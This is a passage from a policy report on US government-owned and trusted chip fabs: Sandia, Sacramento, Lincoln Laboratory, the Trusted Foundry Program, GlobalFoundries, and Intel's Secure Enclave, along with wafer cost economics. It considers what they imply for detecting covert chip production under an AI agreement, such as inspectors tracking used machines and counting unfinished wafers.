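### The Sacramento, Lexington and San Diego fabs

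Three other government-funded fabs in GAO's 2005 survey could make at least small numbers of chips. GAO did not report their process nodes, but it described their work, clean rooms and equipment. The costs in the table are the facilities' own estimates for replacing their equipment.

| Fab | Purpose | Process | Clean room | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia, Albuquerque | Research and hardened chips | 350 nm | 12,500 sq ft at class 1 | $250 million |
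| Defense Microelectronics Activity, Sacramento | Replacements for discontinued chips | Old commercial processes; node not given | 5,500 sq ft at class 100, with cleaner modules | $12 million |
| MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Lexington, Massachusetts | Research and experimental sensors | Node not given | 10,000 sq ft at class 100 and 8,100 at class 10 | $40 million |
| Navy fab, San Diego (closed 2004) | Research and backup production of hardened chips | Similar to Honeywell's; node not given | 7,900 sq ft at class 100, with class 10 modules | $30 million |

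GAO explained that Sandia's equipment was worth several times as much as any of the others' because the lab had to maintain a production capability. A research fab can manage with one machine of each type and can often use second-hand or donated ones.

The Defense Microelectronics Activity is a Defense Department agency that deals with chips companies have stopped making. It buys production processes that companies are abandoning, works out how the old chips were built, and develops and sometimes manufactures replacements. Its equipment cost little because it buys used machines.

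This is a cheap way to set up a fab, and it shows a gap in one proposed method for finding covert ones. Inspectors who tracked only sales of new chip-making machines would miss a plant equipped like the one in Sacramento, so they would have to track used machines too. However, the processes that companies abandon are usually old and unprofitable, so a state that relied on them would be making obsolete chips.

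Lincoln Laboratory, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs for the Defense Department, has a fab mainly for research on sensors and signal processing. It makes devices itself when no company sells them. For example, it built components for a sensor that flew on the Midcourse Space Experiment, a military research satellite. Such a project may need only a few working devices, so the fab is weak evidence about what a state could produce in quantity.

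The Navy's fab in San Diego did research on radiation-hardened chips and at one time produced them for the Trident submarine-launched missile. The Navy then moved that production to a commercial supplier and kept the San Diego fab as a backup. Officials there told GAO that the fab became too expensive to operate when the Trident program stopped paying for it. It closed on 31 October 2004. Sandia was then the only backup to BAE Systems and Honeywell, which had both recently received government money to modernise their plants.

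The San Diego fab and NSA's plant at Fort Meade closed within about two years of each other, and in both cases a company took over the work. Sandia's fab also had few orders, and in 2005 GAO still described it as mainly a research facility. It probably survived because the nuclear weapons budget paid for its basic operation however few chips it made, and because the Energy Department had no other approved source of chips for its warheads.

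## The Trusted Foundry Program: classified chips from commercial plants

The Trusted Foundry Program began in 2004 with a contract under which IBM took over the NSA's chip-making from Fort Meade. A foundry is a fab that makes chips to other organisations' designs. IBM has since left chip manufacturing, but the program still runs, and the government now relies on GlobalFoundries and Intel.

Unlike Fort Meade and MESA, a commercial fab can offer the volume and modern process a large AI project would need. It also has a large workforce, many of them without clearance, and customers who expect their orders on time.

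### The contract with IBM

By 2003 some in Washington feared that the country would run out of domestic fabs it could trust. A statement to the Senate that June warned that East Asian subsidies were drawing chip-making abroad, particularly to China (Congressional Record, 2003). The same year Paul Wolfowitz, then deputy secretary of defense, called for a Defense Trusted Integrated Circuit Strategy. Defense Industry Daily dates the strategy to October 2003, a directive to January 2004 and an announcement to February 2004.

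The Defense Department wanted to keep malicious circuits out of its chips and secret information from leaking. Mak (2015) testified to Congress in GAO's *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* that IBM was the only American company that could do both with leading-edge technology, which GAO defined as 90 nm or finer. NSA set up a Trusted Access Program Office to manage the contract.

Under the "take or pay" contract, the government paid for an agreed amount of work even if it ordered less. This gave IBM a reason to accept a small, demanding customer. The contract consisted of ten one-year options running through fiscal 2013, so the government could leave after any year.

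According to the Department of Defense's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2005), the program's first funding, $30 million for fiscal 2005, would mostly buy prototype chips for the armed services and for DARPA, the department's research agency. It would also pay for secure communications equipment and the building changes needed to clear IBM's fab in Burlington, Vermont, for classified work. The next year's funding would do the same for the fab in East Fishkill, New York.

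NSA planned to match these sums. Clearing both plants therefore can't have cost more than the roughly $120 million that the two organisations budgeted over those two years. It probably cost much less, because the same money also bought chips. By comparison, NSA estimated that modernising Fort Meade would cost $1.7 billion. IBM also delivered to its standard commercial requirements and replaced damaged parts free of charge, so the government was paying to use an existing process and did not have to develop one.

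### How a secret design goes through an ordinary fab

GlobalFoundries took over both IBM plants in 2015. The Trusted Access Program Office's *Foundry Flow* describes how a government chip now enters the company's fabs. The customer designs the chip, using the fab's process design kit and a library of ready-made circuit blocks that the office has bought. The customer then submits a layout file in one of two standard formats, GDSII or OASIS.

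The fab's staff don't need to know what the chip is for, but a specialist could work that out from the layout, so the layout file is probably the most sensitive thing the plant receives. The secure communications equipment at Burlington and East Fishkill was presumably there to carry such files.

The masks carry the same layout as the file but can't be encrypted, so someone has to guard them whenever they are not in a machine. Between orders, someone has to keep them under guard or destroy them.

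Wafers are harder to isolate. A dedicated run carries one customer's design, while a multi-project wafer carries several, like the shared wafers at Sandia. The program office says that customers on a shared wafer usually receive loose chips, and customers with a dedicated run receive whole wafers. Handing out loose chips protects customers on a shared wafer from one another, because the whole wafer would contain everyone's designs.

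A fab can process secret wafers on the same machines as commercial ones. Modern fabs move wafers in closed carriers and identify each batch by a code, which the software uses to look up what each machine should do. A technician who maintains an etching machine needs the batch code and the settings, but not the customer's name.

Staff without clearances could learn a good deal unless the plant took care to prevent it. A scheduler knows how many wafers are in each batch and when they are due. Anyone who puts a wafer under a microscope can see how large the chips are and which areas are memory, because memory forms regular blocks. Staff also notice which colleagues can enter rooms that are closed to them.

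The fab usually delivers these prototypes without testing whether the circuits work. It can check its own process by measuring simple test patterns printed in the gaps between chips, and the customer tests the circuits. This keeps the test program, and the secrets in it, out of the plant. A customer without its own test laboratory can use a company the department has accredited to do the testing.

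Scrap needs as much protection as finished chips, because a wafer with one faulty layer still shows the rest of the design. There can be a lot of scrap, as Fort Meade's low yield on large chips shows. A secure plant has to keep count of broken wafers, failed chips and old masks until it destroys them. Under an AI agreement, inspectors would want those records too, because a fab's operators could divert good chips by recording them as scrap.

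### Clearances and accreditation

The Defense Microelectronics Activity, the agency with the small fab in Sacramento, decides which companies may take part. The Trusted Access Program Office's *Trusted Supplier Program* lists the services the agency accredits, from design and mask-making through fabrication to packaging and testing. The agency also accredits brokers and "aggregators", which combine several customers' designs. A trusted supplier must keep a chain of custody, a record of who held the chip at every step. It must also prevent tampering, protect the chip from reverse engineering, and face no reasonable threat of supply disruption.

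NDIA's *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (2024), a presentation to a conference of the defence industry's trade association, is more specific about what a company must have:

- cleared buildings and cleared personnel
- a written chain-of-custody plan, with procedures and records
- systems for managing quality and for controlling which version of a design or process is in use
- controls on the production process
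- internal and external audits

Category 1A, which Sandia National Laboratories holds, is the strictest level and covers both classified and unclassified chips. The Defense Microelectronics Activity audits each applicant's procedures, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency inspects the building. I-Connect007 counted 78 accredited facilities some years ago.

Not everyone who works at a cleared plant needs a clearance. American industrial security rules require clearances for certain senior managers and for every employee who will have access to classified information. Other employees can work in the same building as long as the company keeps that information away from them. In a fab, the cleared group would include those who prepare the layout data, handle the masks, and have custody of classified wafers and scrap. Companies have good reason to keep this group small because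 vetting is slow and foreign engineers normally can't get an American clearance.

Most accredited suppliers have had little of this work. The department began accrediting companies other than IBM in 2006, mainly for older technologies, and by August 2014 there were 63 of them, 15 of which had fabs. Industry officials told GAO that customers hardly used them because they lacked IBM's technology. Blessing notes that, unlike IBM, they had no guaranteed orders and could only bid for contracts.

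The department tried to create demand through a 2012 instruction, DoDI 5200.44, which requires a trusted supplier for any chip designed, made or adapted for a specific military use in the most important systems. The requirement covers ASICs but not the far more numerous standard chips in military equipment.

### New owners

In October 2014 IBM announced plans to transfer its fabs to GlobalFoundries, and the transfer was complete by July 2015. GlobalFoundries is headquartered in the United States, but its main investor was Mubadala, an investment fund of the United Arab Emirates. The deal put plants that made chips for American encryption equipment under foreign ownership, and GAO found no near-term alternative to them.

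The sale needed approval from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews takeovers for security risks. According to the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Trusted State-of-the-Art Foundry Access* (2018), the review led to a separate American subsidiary, GlobalFoundries U.S. 2, which signed a special security agreement. Such an agreement lets a foreign owner keep representatives on the subsidiary's board, but American directors with security clearances outnumber them and control access to classified work. The program office then transferred IBM's contract to the subsidiary.

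Blessing describes this as the original 2004 contract. The Potomac Institute gives a more precise account, in which the first contract had expired in 2013 and GlobalFoundries inherited a renewal covering 2014 to 2023. This fits the company's description of its 2023 contract as the third in a row.

The security agreement could keep the owner away from the designs, but it couldn't make the company invest in newer technology. In 2018 GlobalFoundries decided to stop at 12 nm, and in 2019 it sold the East Fishkill plant to another American chipmaker, ON Semiconductor. The program could no longer supply the most advanced chips. Either side could also have ended the contract at any annual renewal, and the Potomac Institute warned in 2018 that GlobalFoundries, which had never made a profit, might well end it.

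GlobalFoundries stayed in the program. In 2023 the Defense Department accredited the company's fab in Malta, New York, in Category 1A, and Electronics360's *GlobalFoundries becomes DoD trusted supplier* (2023) reports that this covered its 12 nm process. The department had asked Congress for money to access the company's 14 nm fab six years earlier, in May 2017. Contracts and funding may explain much of that delay, but accrediting a large working fab evidently takes time too.

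In September 2023 the Defense Department awarded GlobalFoundries a new ten-year contract for chips at 12 nm and larger. GlobalFoundries (2023) put the spending ceiling at $3.1 billion and the first award at $17.3 million. The company's security levels range from its own commercial protections, through handling under arms-export rules, to Category 1A, the strictest. Customers therefore pay for the strictest level only for chips that require it.

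On 31 July 2026, the quantum-computing company IonQ completed its $1.8 billion purchase of SkyWater Technology, a smaller foundry with a Category 1A plant in Bloomington, Minnesota. According to *FTC approves IonQ acquisition of SkyWater semiconductor foundry* (Godoy, 2026), the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission wanted IonQ to guarantee fair access for rival quantum companies that also used the foundry. The other commissioner disagreed, and the commission let the sale proceed without conditions. SkyWater remains a Category 1A supplier under its own name.

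An accreditation can survive a change of owner because most of the security is in the building and its staff. SkyWater Technology (2017) announced its accreditation within two weeks of the company's creation, a much shorter wait than Malta's. Defense and Munitions reports that the Minnesota plant had first reached Category 1A in 2010, so the new company took over a plant that already had the procedures and, presumably, many of the cleared people.

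### What the program cost, and how much of the plants it used

The program has been cheap by chip-making standards. The figures below come from Defense Department budgets, including the Defense Logistics Agency's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017).

| Fiscal year | Defense Department funding | Status in the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | $30.0 million | Planned |
| 2007 | $41.3 million | Past year |
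| 2008 | $43.2 million | Current year |
| 2016 | $49.2 million | Past year |
| 2017 | $52.9 million | Current year |
| 2018 | $86.7 million | Requested |
| 2019 | $52.8 million | Forecast |

The early figures cover only about half the total because NSA was due to contribute an equal amount. NSA handed the program office to the Defense Microelectronics Activity in fiscal 2016. The jump in fiscal 2018 was part of a one-year increase intended to pay for access to the 14 nm fab, secure computer systems for chip designers, and work on chips that customers can program after manufacture.

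These budgets probably leave out much of what the government spent on the chips. The 2023 contract allows average spending of $310 million a year, several times the program's annual budget in the 2010s. Weapons programs and their contractors presumably pay for most of their own orders.

The Potomac Institute estimated that the contract brought in less than 2% of GlobalFoundries' revenue, which is the best available figure for the defence share of the plants' business. The company's sales were then roughly $6 billion a year, so the contract would have brought in less than about $120 million a year.

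This was a share of the whole company's revenue, including its fabs in Germany and Singapore. The defence share at Burlington and East Fishkill must have been higher, since the trusted work was concentrated there. But small batches of unusual chips cost more per wafer than mass production, so the defence share of wafers would have been lower than its share of revenue. Defence work was probably a few per cent of the wafers at those two plants.

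A customer of this size has little influence. The Defense Logistics Agency put the department's share of the world chip market below 0.1%.

### Using a plant that nobody has cleared

In 2018 the Potomac Institute recommended split fabrication, a way to use modern fabs without having to trust them. A commercial fab makes the chip's lower layers, which contain the transistors. A secure government plant then adds the upper layers of metal wiring that connect the transistors.

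Without the wiring, the first plant has an enormous number of transistors but little information about what they do together. It cannot easily copy the chip, and it would struggle to insert a malicious circuit in the right place. The secure plant can use older machines because the upper wires on a chip are much wider than the transistors, so the government would avoid the cost of the most advanced equipment.

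The two plants have to work closely together, however. Their wafers must be the same size, and the second plant has to line up its wires with contacts that another company's machines have printed. If the finished chips fail, each plant can blame the other. Splitting the work also doesn't fully hide the design. Design software tends to place connected parts close together to keep wires short, so an attacker who has the lower layers can guess some of the missing connections.

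The institute argued that split fabrication would guarantee long-term access, because the secure plant could work with any commercial partner. This seems too optimistic. The government could replace a partner that left, but it would have to match its wiring process to the new partner's transistors and prove that the results were reliable. It would still depend on finding a company willing to take small orders. In 2018 the institute complained that the department had not acted on all of the institute's 2015 recommendations, which included split fabrication.

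Split fabrication keeps staff at the first fab from knowing exactly what they are making, but a state breaking an AI agreement would need to hide how many chips it made, and those staff would still know how many wafers they had shipped. The method could help such a state if inspectors counted only finished chips. A fab could ship wafers that had transistors but no upper wiring, and a second plant could finish them with older, easily bought machines. Inspectors would therefore have to count every wafer that left a fab, finished or not.

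The Defense Department can also examine the chips themselves. DARPA's *TRUST* program funded ways to test military chips for malicious circuits when the department didn't trust the plant that made them. In 2025 the department issued an instruction, DoDI 5200.50, that requires evidence-based assurance in its decisions about microelectronics. Under this approach, officials judge a chip by measurements and records from its design and manufacture, not only by the supplier's clearances. Blessing describes the approach's main purpose as giving the department more ways to manage risk, especially when it has no trusted supplier.

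The U.S. Air Force's *MQA Report* quotes a committee as saying that such methods are attractive because commercial fabs could make the designs in high volume without cleared staff or classified facilities. But the department had told its Inspector General that it could not plan a transition until the method had proved at least as protective as the Trusted Foundry model.

That caution is reasonable for classified designs, because a good test can show that nobody has altered a chip but not that nobody has copied its layout. The older instruction also remains in force, and since February 2024 the head of the relevant military service or agency has had to approve purchases from suppliers that are not trusted. Evidence-based assurance is therefore more likely to open new fabs to sensitive but unclassified chips than to replace cleared plants for the most secret ones.

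### Intel and the Secure Enclave

When GlobalFoundries stopped at 12 nm, Intel was the only American company still making the most advanced processors. *Intel reaches deal to make chips for US military* (Hawkins and King, 2024) reports that Pentagon officials insisted on an American supplier. They therefore had little choice, and in September 2024 the government awarded Intel up to $3 billion for Secure Enclave.

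The award followed a public dispute over funding. The Pentagon had agreed to contribute $2.5 billion but withdrew in February 2024. Congress then told the Commerce Department to cover the full cost from the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip-making. Tom's Hardware reports that this is why Intel's separate commercial grant fell from a proposed $8.5 billion to $7.86 billion. *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply* (Albon, 2024) reported that the Pentagon kept oversight of the program.

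Secure Enclave operates within Intel's commercial manufacturing rather than in a separate fab. In *Intel Secure Enclave*, Gleason, who heads the government technologies unit in Intel's foundry business, calls it a "protected overlay." It covers design, fabrication and packaging, and Intel runs it with the Department of the Air Force. Hawkins and King reported that it spans several states and includes a plant in Arizona.

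Its main process is Intel 18A (for 18 angstroms, or 1.8 nm), the company's most advanced process in volume production. The United States now has an arrangement for making classified chips on a process close to the commercial frontier, which neither Fort Meade nor Sandia ever offered.

In July 2026 Intel announced the end of RAMP-C, a program begun in 2021 in which defence and commercial companies designed and made test chips on 18A. The defence customers can now move to Secure Enclave for production. Intel has named some of them, including Trusted Semiconductor Solutions and Reliable MicroSystems. It has also publicly shown a product, Starfire, which James (2026) describes in *Intel's new space-grade Starfire chip is a Panther Lake SoC* as a chip for spacecraft, designed for the US government, with a processor made on 18A.

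Intel's accounts are the best evidence of progress. Intel announced that the government agreed in August 2025 to take 433.3 million of its shares, a 9.9% stake, at $20.47 each. The government received most of the shares at once. Intel placed the other 159 million in escrow, to be released as it received $3.2 billion in Secure Enclave payments for completed work.

Intel's quarterly report shows that 143 million of those shares were still in escrow on 27 June 2026, and that 13 million had been released since the start of the year. If releases are proportional to payments, the government had paid about $320 million, a tenth of the total, mostly in the first half of 2026. The program was therefore speeding up but still at an early stage.

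Intel's share price rose so much that the government's stake was worth about $36 billion by April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion* (2026). Under accounting rules, Intel had to record the higher value of the escrowed shares as a loss. That loss, which resulted from a contract for secret chips, came to $12.5 billion in the second quarter, more than the company's entire net loss.

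Even staff changes reach the press. *Head of Intel's US Government Business Leaves After Less Than A Year* (Martin, 2026) reported in November 2026, citing James Chew's LinkedIn profile, that he had left the unit that sells to the government. Yet Bloomberg's description of Secure Enclave as "secretive" is fair, because Intel, the Commerce Department and the Pentagon all declined to comment before the award, and outsiders still can't tell which classified chips the program makes or how many.

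### Hiding an order in a working fab

A small share of a large fab can exceed the whole output of a secure one. If a commercial plant starts 30,000 300-mm wafers a month and sets aside 2% for secret work, that share is 600 wafers a month. Fort Meade started the equivalent of 250 a month in 1998, and MESA about 250 a year in 2016. The customer for the secret work also gets the plant's current process, a trained workforce and machines that other customers have largely paid for.

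A violator would also find a declared fab attractive because it already has the hundreds of machines they would have to buy secretly for a covert one. Its electricity use and lorry traffic have an innocent explanation.

The Trusted Foundry Program's public list of accredited plants for October 2016 gives each plant's town and services, along with a contact's name, email address and telephone number. The American government had no reason to hide these details, since companies need to know where to send their orders. Under an AI agreement, inspectors would start with these plants.

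A large secret order would also be hard to hide from the workforce. Other customers would probably not notice an order that took 2% of capacity, but one that took 20% would delay their own orders, and the planners would have to explain why. Mask shops, wafer suppliers and accountants would each see part of the extra work. Equipment makers' engineers, some of them foreign, often maintain the machines on site, and the machines record how many wafers they process. A publicly traded company would have to mislead its investors as well.

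IBM, GlobalFoundries and Intel have kept secret what they made for the government, but there is no sign that they tried to hide from their own staff how much their fabs produced. Their success is good evidence that a mixed workforce can keep designs secret, but much weaker evidence that thousands of employees would fail to notice, or agree to conceal, a large number of undeclared wafers.

The way these plants operate suggests a compromise for a declared fab where the government keeps inspectors out of the classified areas. Inspectors could check the number of blank wafers going in against the finished wafers and scrap coming out, all in closed containers. They would not need to see the layout files, masks or test programs, which contain most of the secrets. The government would have to reveal roughly how much classified work the plant did, which it may also regard as secret. Inspectors would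 also need some way to confirm that the sealed wafers were not AI chips, perhaps by measuring the size of the chips without seeing the circuits.

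## Why secure plants fall behind in technology

No fab that the US government owns makes chips near the commercial frontier. Radack, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Semiconductor Industrial Base Focus Study*, found that the Defense Department had no production of its own below 65 nm, while companies were already selling 14 nm chips. The main reason is low volume. A fab costs almost as much to own when it makes few chips as when it runs at full capacity, and the secure plants make very few chips by commercial standards.

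### The cost of a wafer

A simple formula gives the rough cost of making one wafer:

cost per wafer = (yearly fixed cost ÷ wafers made that year) + materials per wafer

The fixed cost covers the building, machines and permanent staff, which the owner pays for even if the plant processes no wafers. Materials include blank wafers, chemicals and gases.

Radack and colleagues, who visited chipmakers with a Pentagon team, estimated that a leading-edge fab cost $10 billion to $14 billion and stayed at the leading edge for about five years. Such a fab typically processed 30,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, each 300 mm across. Spread over five years, a $12 billion fab therefore costs $2.4 billion a year, before wages and maintenance. The figures in the table are based on an assumed materials cost of $1,000 a wafer.

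| Output of the same $12 billion fab | Wafers a year | Cost per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial volume, 40,000 a month | 480,000 | $6,000 |
| Fort Meade's volume in 1998 | 3,000 | $801,000 |
| MESA's volume in 2016 | 250 | $9.6 million |

A fab built for 3,000 wafers a year would be smaller, but its cost wouldn't fall in proportion to its output, because it would still need a machine for every step, as MESA does. Even if it cost only a tenth as much, each wafer would cost $81,000, more than 13 times the commercial figure.

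Breakdowns make small fabs even more expensive. *Solving America's Chip Manufacturing Crisis*, a 2025 article in the policy journal American Affairs, explains that a large fab can cover a failed machine with a little spare capacity. A fab with 20 machines of one type might keep one extra, which adds 5% to the cost of those machines. A fab with only one must either buy a second, which doubles the cost, or stop work during repairs. The Taiwanese company TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, uses the term "mini-fab" for a fab with 10,000 wafer starts a month, 40 times Fort Meade's output, and rates its operating costs as high.

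The Defense Microelectronics Activity spent $32.4 million maintaining its Sacramento fab between January 2014 and July 2019, according to an Inspector General's finding cited in the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024). In that time the fab supplied five lots of wafers, at about $6.5 million per lot. The National Academies committee remarked that $30 million might be a modest price if it kept an important old weapon in service. That is reasonable when no company will make the part.

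### Why each new generation costs more

The Defense Science Board's *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005), by a committee that advises the Pentagon, expected the investment in a new fab to double every second generation. Prices have risen steeply since the 1990s:

| Year | Price of a new fab | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | $175 million to $1 billion | Department of Defense Inspector General |
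| 2005 | About $3 billion | Defense Science Board |
| 2016 | $10 billion to $14 billion | Radack and colleagues |
| 2025 | $20 billion to $30 billion or more | American Affairs |

Inflation explains only a small part of this, since American consumer prices roughly doubled over the same 30 years. Fabs have also grown, but the machines themselves cost far more. Finer patterns need more precise lithography, and usually more layers, so each wafer spends longer in the most expensive equipment. The board added that the deposition and etching steps for the finest circuits made economic sense only on 300-mm wafers. Fort Meade and MESA used 150-mm wafers, so they would have had to replace almost every machine to catch up.

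A commercial chipmaker pays for the next generation of technology with sales of the current one. A secure plant has few sales, so its owner has to ask for a very large sum at once, and again about five years later. The NSA's $1.7 billion upgrade, spread over five years at the plant's 1998 output, would have added more than $110,000 to the cost of every 300-mm-equivalent wafer. An owner who can't afford the upgrade can still use the old fab to make old chips.

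Each design also has fixed costs. In 2005 a set of masks for a 90 nm chip cost more than $1 million. That adds at least $100 a wafer to an order of 10,000 wafers and at least $50,000 a wafer to an order of 20. Customers can share a set of masks, but only if all their designs use the same production process.

Pooling every defence order would not have filled a modern fab. The Defense Science Board estimated the Defense Department's demand for ASICs at $300 million to $400 million a year, and thought even this was probably too high. A $3 billion fab that lasts five years costs $600 million a year before operating costs. One plant also could not have made all the orders, because radio circuits, hardened chips and ordinary digital chips need different materials and processes. Chipmakers told Radack and colleagues that the department should combine its orders anyway, but its buyers had been unwilling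 or unable to move their designs to a common process.

Even Intel has struggled with scale. American Affairs estimates that one of today's largest fabs could make about 262 million processors a year, more than the perhaps 190 million to 230 million Intel sold in 2023.

Defence customers also often want old chips. An incomplete survey cited by the Defense Science Board found that custom chips in weapons such as the F-22 fighter and the M-1 tank generally had features no smaller than 0.9 micron, a 1980s technology. Weapons take so long to develop that their chips may be nearly out of production by the time the weapons go into production. A plant that serves such customers, or makes hardened chips for warheads as Sandia does, has less reason to modernise.

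### The attempt to build a cheap small fab

In September 1988 DARPA and the Air Force hired Texas Instruments to develop a fab that could fill small orders economically, under a project called the Microelectronic Manufacturing Science and Technology program. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General, the program's managers projected that the fab would cost about $30 million, compared with $175 million for a conventional one, and make about 50,000 chips a year.

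The designers wanted a highly automated plant that could switch quickly from one chip to another. Their techniques included rapid thermal processing, in which lamps briefly heat a single wafer. A conventional furnace heats a large batch slowly, which suits long runs of one design. The program also produced software for planning production, scheduling machines and tracking wafers.

The original contract was worth $112.6 million, of which Texas Instruments agreed to pay 32%. In May 1991 the two sides cut it to $86 million because money was short, and dropped the requirement to build a plant. The main work ended in June 1993 with a demonstration of the methods, so nobody tested the $30 million price.

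Even as planned, the fab would have been cheap to buy but not especially cheap for its capacity. It would have required $600 of investment per chip of yearly capacity. Fort Meade cost about $125 million and made 450,000 chips in 1998, or about $280 per chip of yearly output. The comparison is rough, because most of Fort Meade's chips were probably small and NSA may have bought more machines after the plant opened.

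In 1988 the program office named NSA and two Air Force repair depots, in Sacramento, California, and Ogden, Utah, as possible buyers. By the time of the audit, none of the three planned to buy.

The Sacramento depot applied for money to buy a fab in fiscal 1993. Pentagon officials refused because the depot could not show that the purchase would pay. It did not know how many chips it would make, and the program office had not worked out what the fab would cost to run. That year Sacramento bought about 200 ASICs for $250,000, or $1,250 each. Had it made those 200 chips a year in its own fab, each would have cost $30,000 before running costs, with the price of the fab spread over five years. On that basis, it would have had to make 4,800 chips a year to match the $1,250 it was already paying. Even the whole department's direct purchases, fewer than 8,000 ASICs a year, would not have filled the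 fab.

Ogden substituted field-programmable gate arrays, mass-produced chips that the customer configures after manufacture. It bought about 2,000 of them in fiscal 1993 at roughly $200 each. Using these chips can add weight and power consumption, which a repair depot could accept more easily than a satellite designer. In a Lockheed Martin comparison for a space system, which the Defense Science Board reproduced, custom chips cost $30 million and took 27 months to develop, while programmable ones cost $1.5 million and took five months. But the programmable version weighed 412 pounds instead of 260 and used 4,200 watts instead of 2,600.

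NSA already had National Semiconductor's technology and a plant it was not fully using. The Army and Navy told the auditors they did not need such a fab either.

The auditors therefore recommended cancelling a follow-on project that would have cost the Air Force $7.4 million. The Air Force replied that the program was never meant to supply the department with fabs, so the lack of buyers was irrelevant. It wanted commercial chipmakers to adopt the methods so that small orders would be cheaper for the contractors who bought most of the department's chips. It also said that NSA, Sandia and other organisations had shown great interest.

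Managers at those organisations told the auditors that they had little interest in continuing. The auditors accepted that the program had shown that low-cost methods were feasible, but they called its wider contribution "somewhat nebulous" and suggested that DARPA pay for any further work.

The Air Force had correctly described the program as it stood after the 1991 cut, and companies were already adopting some of the techniques. But large fabs could use those techniques too, so wider adoption would not necessarily narrow the gap between large and small plants.

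In 2005 the Defense Science Board called for another attempt to develop methods for low-volume chip production, with the government, chipmakers and equipment makers working together. It hoped for something like the small steel mills that had revived part of the American steel industry. In 2016, chipmakers told Radack and colleagues that methods designed for low-volume defence production were unlikely to feature in their main research plans.

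### Proposals for a modern government fab

Several groups have since considered whether the government should own a modern fab, and none has publicly recommended a complete one. The Defense Science Board reported in 2005 that officials considered the cost of keeping NSA's plant near the state of the art "prohibitive". The board put the price of a commercial fab at $3 billion but gave no estimate for a smaller government one. It accepted the IBM contract as a temporary solution and wanted policies to keep commercial fabs in the United States.

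In 2018 the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies compared five ways to replace GlobalFoundries if the company stopped supplying the department:

- invite new bids for the existing contract
- build a complete fab that the government would own and operate
- buy the GlobalFoundries plants that already made trusted chips
- use split fabrication, with a government plant adding the wiring
- buy standard commercial chips

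Cost was one of the institute's criteria, but its published summary gives no prices. The institute chose split fabrication, partly to avoid building a complete fab and keeping it up to date. Buying the existing plants would have preserved the processes that weapons already used, but the most advanced process at East Fishkill was 32 nm. Because GlobalFoundries had decided to stop at 12 nm, the government also could not have relied on it for later generations.

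The Defense Science Board's *Ensuring Microelectronics Superiority* (2022) may contain a plan for a government fab with cost estimates, but its findings and recommendations are classified. The public summary lists a September 2020 briefing by the American chip industry's trade association on a study of fabrication costs. The Defense Department has therefore at least considered the costs in more detail than it has published.

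The National Academies committee discussed a plant that the government would own and a company would run. The Air Force already does this with aircraft. It owns most of the Fort Worth factory space where Lockheed Martin builds the F-35. For chips, the committee thought that majority ownership "seems excessive", because defence orders would fill only a small part of a commercial fab. It preferred a minority share that came with guaranteed access, but gave no price.

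A rough calculation supports the committee. Five per cent of a $30 billion fab costs $1.5 billion, less than NSA's estimate for modernising Fort Meade. If the fab starts 100,000 wafers a month, that share is 5,000 wafers a month, or 20 times Fort Meade's output. The government would still have to pay for the wafers it ordered.

A pilot line, where engineers develop a process before mass production, is cheaper than a full fab but still expensive. In 2024 the Belgian research centre imec announced a budget of €2.5 billion for NanoIC, a pilot line for chips beyond 2 nm.

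### A state that ignores the cost

All these groups advised a government that could buy chips elsewhere. NSA turned to IBM, the Navy to a commercial supplier and Ogden to programmable chips. Sandia, which had no such alternative for its warhead chips, has kept its fab. The closures are therefore good evidence that governments prefer cheaper suppliers, but not that a state without such suppliers would give up making chips.

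American Affairs calls it "economically and technically impossible" for the Pentagon to create its own leading-edge chipmakers, because defence purchases are too small to pay for the research and the successive fabs. This is persuasive for a normal procurement program, but a state that thought secret chips vital could pay the losses. If it could reproduce imec's pilot line for €2.5 billion and run it for five years at 3,000 wafers a year, each wafer would cost about €170,000. That would ruin a company, but any major military power could afford €500 million a year.

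A state breaking an agreement might not be able to reproduce Imec's line at any price. Imec can buy from the world's equipment makers, but the state would have to deceive them or do without their machines. The Defense Science Board counted only five countries that supplied the most advanced machines for lithography, etching, ion implantation and one important kind of deposition. Only Japan and the Netherlands were significant suppliers of advanced lithography machines.

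That concentration helps only if the suppliers cooperate. In 2005 a Chinese buyer who could not get an American export licence could often buy a comparable machine from Europe or elsewhere in Asia. Only one company now makes EUV lithography machines. A smuggled machine would also need spare parts and expert maintenance for years, and would be as hard to keep running as Sandia's two unsupported lithography machines.

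Know-how is easier to obtain than machines but harder to use. Equipment makers supply much process knowledge with their products, and experienced engineers can move between countries. Technology leaked even from the low-volume program. A companion audit in 1994 found that Texas Instruments had improperly licensed some of the program's technology to a foreign company.

Intel's experience shows that money and expertise do not guarantee that a chipmaker will keep up. The company had access to all the leading suppliers, but long delays to its 10 nm process helped put it behind TSMC. In 2021 it began a recovery plan costing about $100 billion. Three years later its manufacturing was still a generation behind, and outside companies were making about 30% of the silicon in its products. A state working in secret, with fewer suppliers and less experience, would probably take longer to catch up.

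A new process also has to produce enough working chips. Radack and colleagues explain that a wafer goes through hundreds of steps and that each must succeed more than 99.9% of the time. If 500 steps each succeed 99.9% of the time, about 61% of the chips work, compared with fewer than 1% if each step succeeds 99% of the time.

Engineers raise yield by running many wafers and tracing the causes of failure, so a plant with few wafers learns slowly. Radack and colleagues add that a leading-edge fab has to run almost continuously to keep its process under control. A state that needed only a few chips might therefore have to process many more wafers than those chips required.

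A low yield limits how many good chips a state gets, even if the state can afford to throw away the rest. A plant with a 10% yield produces a fifth as many good chips as one with a 50% yield and the same machines. A company would respond by buying more machines, which is what a state cut off from suppliers would find hardest.

These limits are much weaker for older chips, because the machines are easier to buy and many engineers know the processes. A state willing to accept old technology could probably keep a small fab running for years, as Sandia has, if it could find spare parts.

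## What outsiders knew about the American plants

Chip engineers knew about NSA's fab before it was fully operating, and Sandia publicised its own. The main plants in the Trusted Foundry Program were well-known factories before they took any classified work. The government said less about what the chips did, who used them and, in NSA's case, how many the plant could make. Information reached outsiders by several routes, some of which a state hiding a fab could block much more easily than others.

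### How NSA's plant became known

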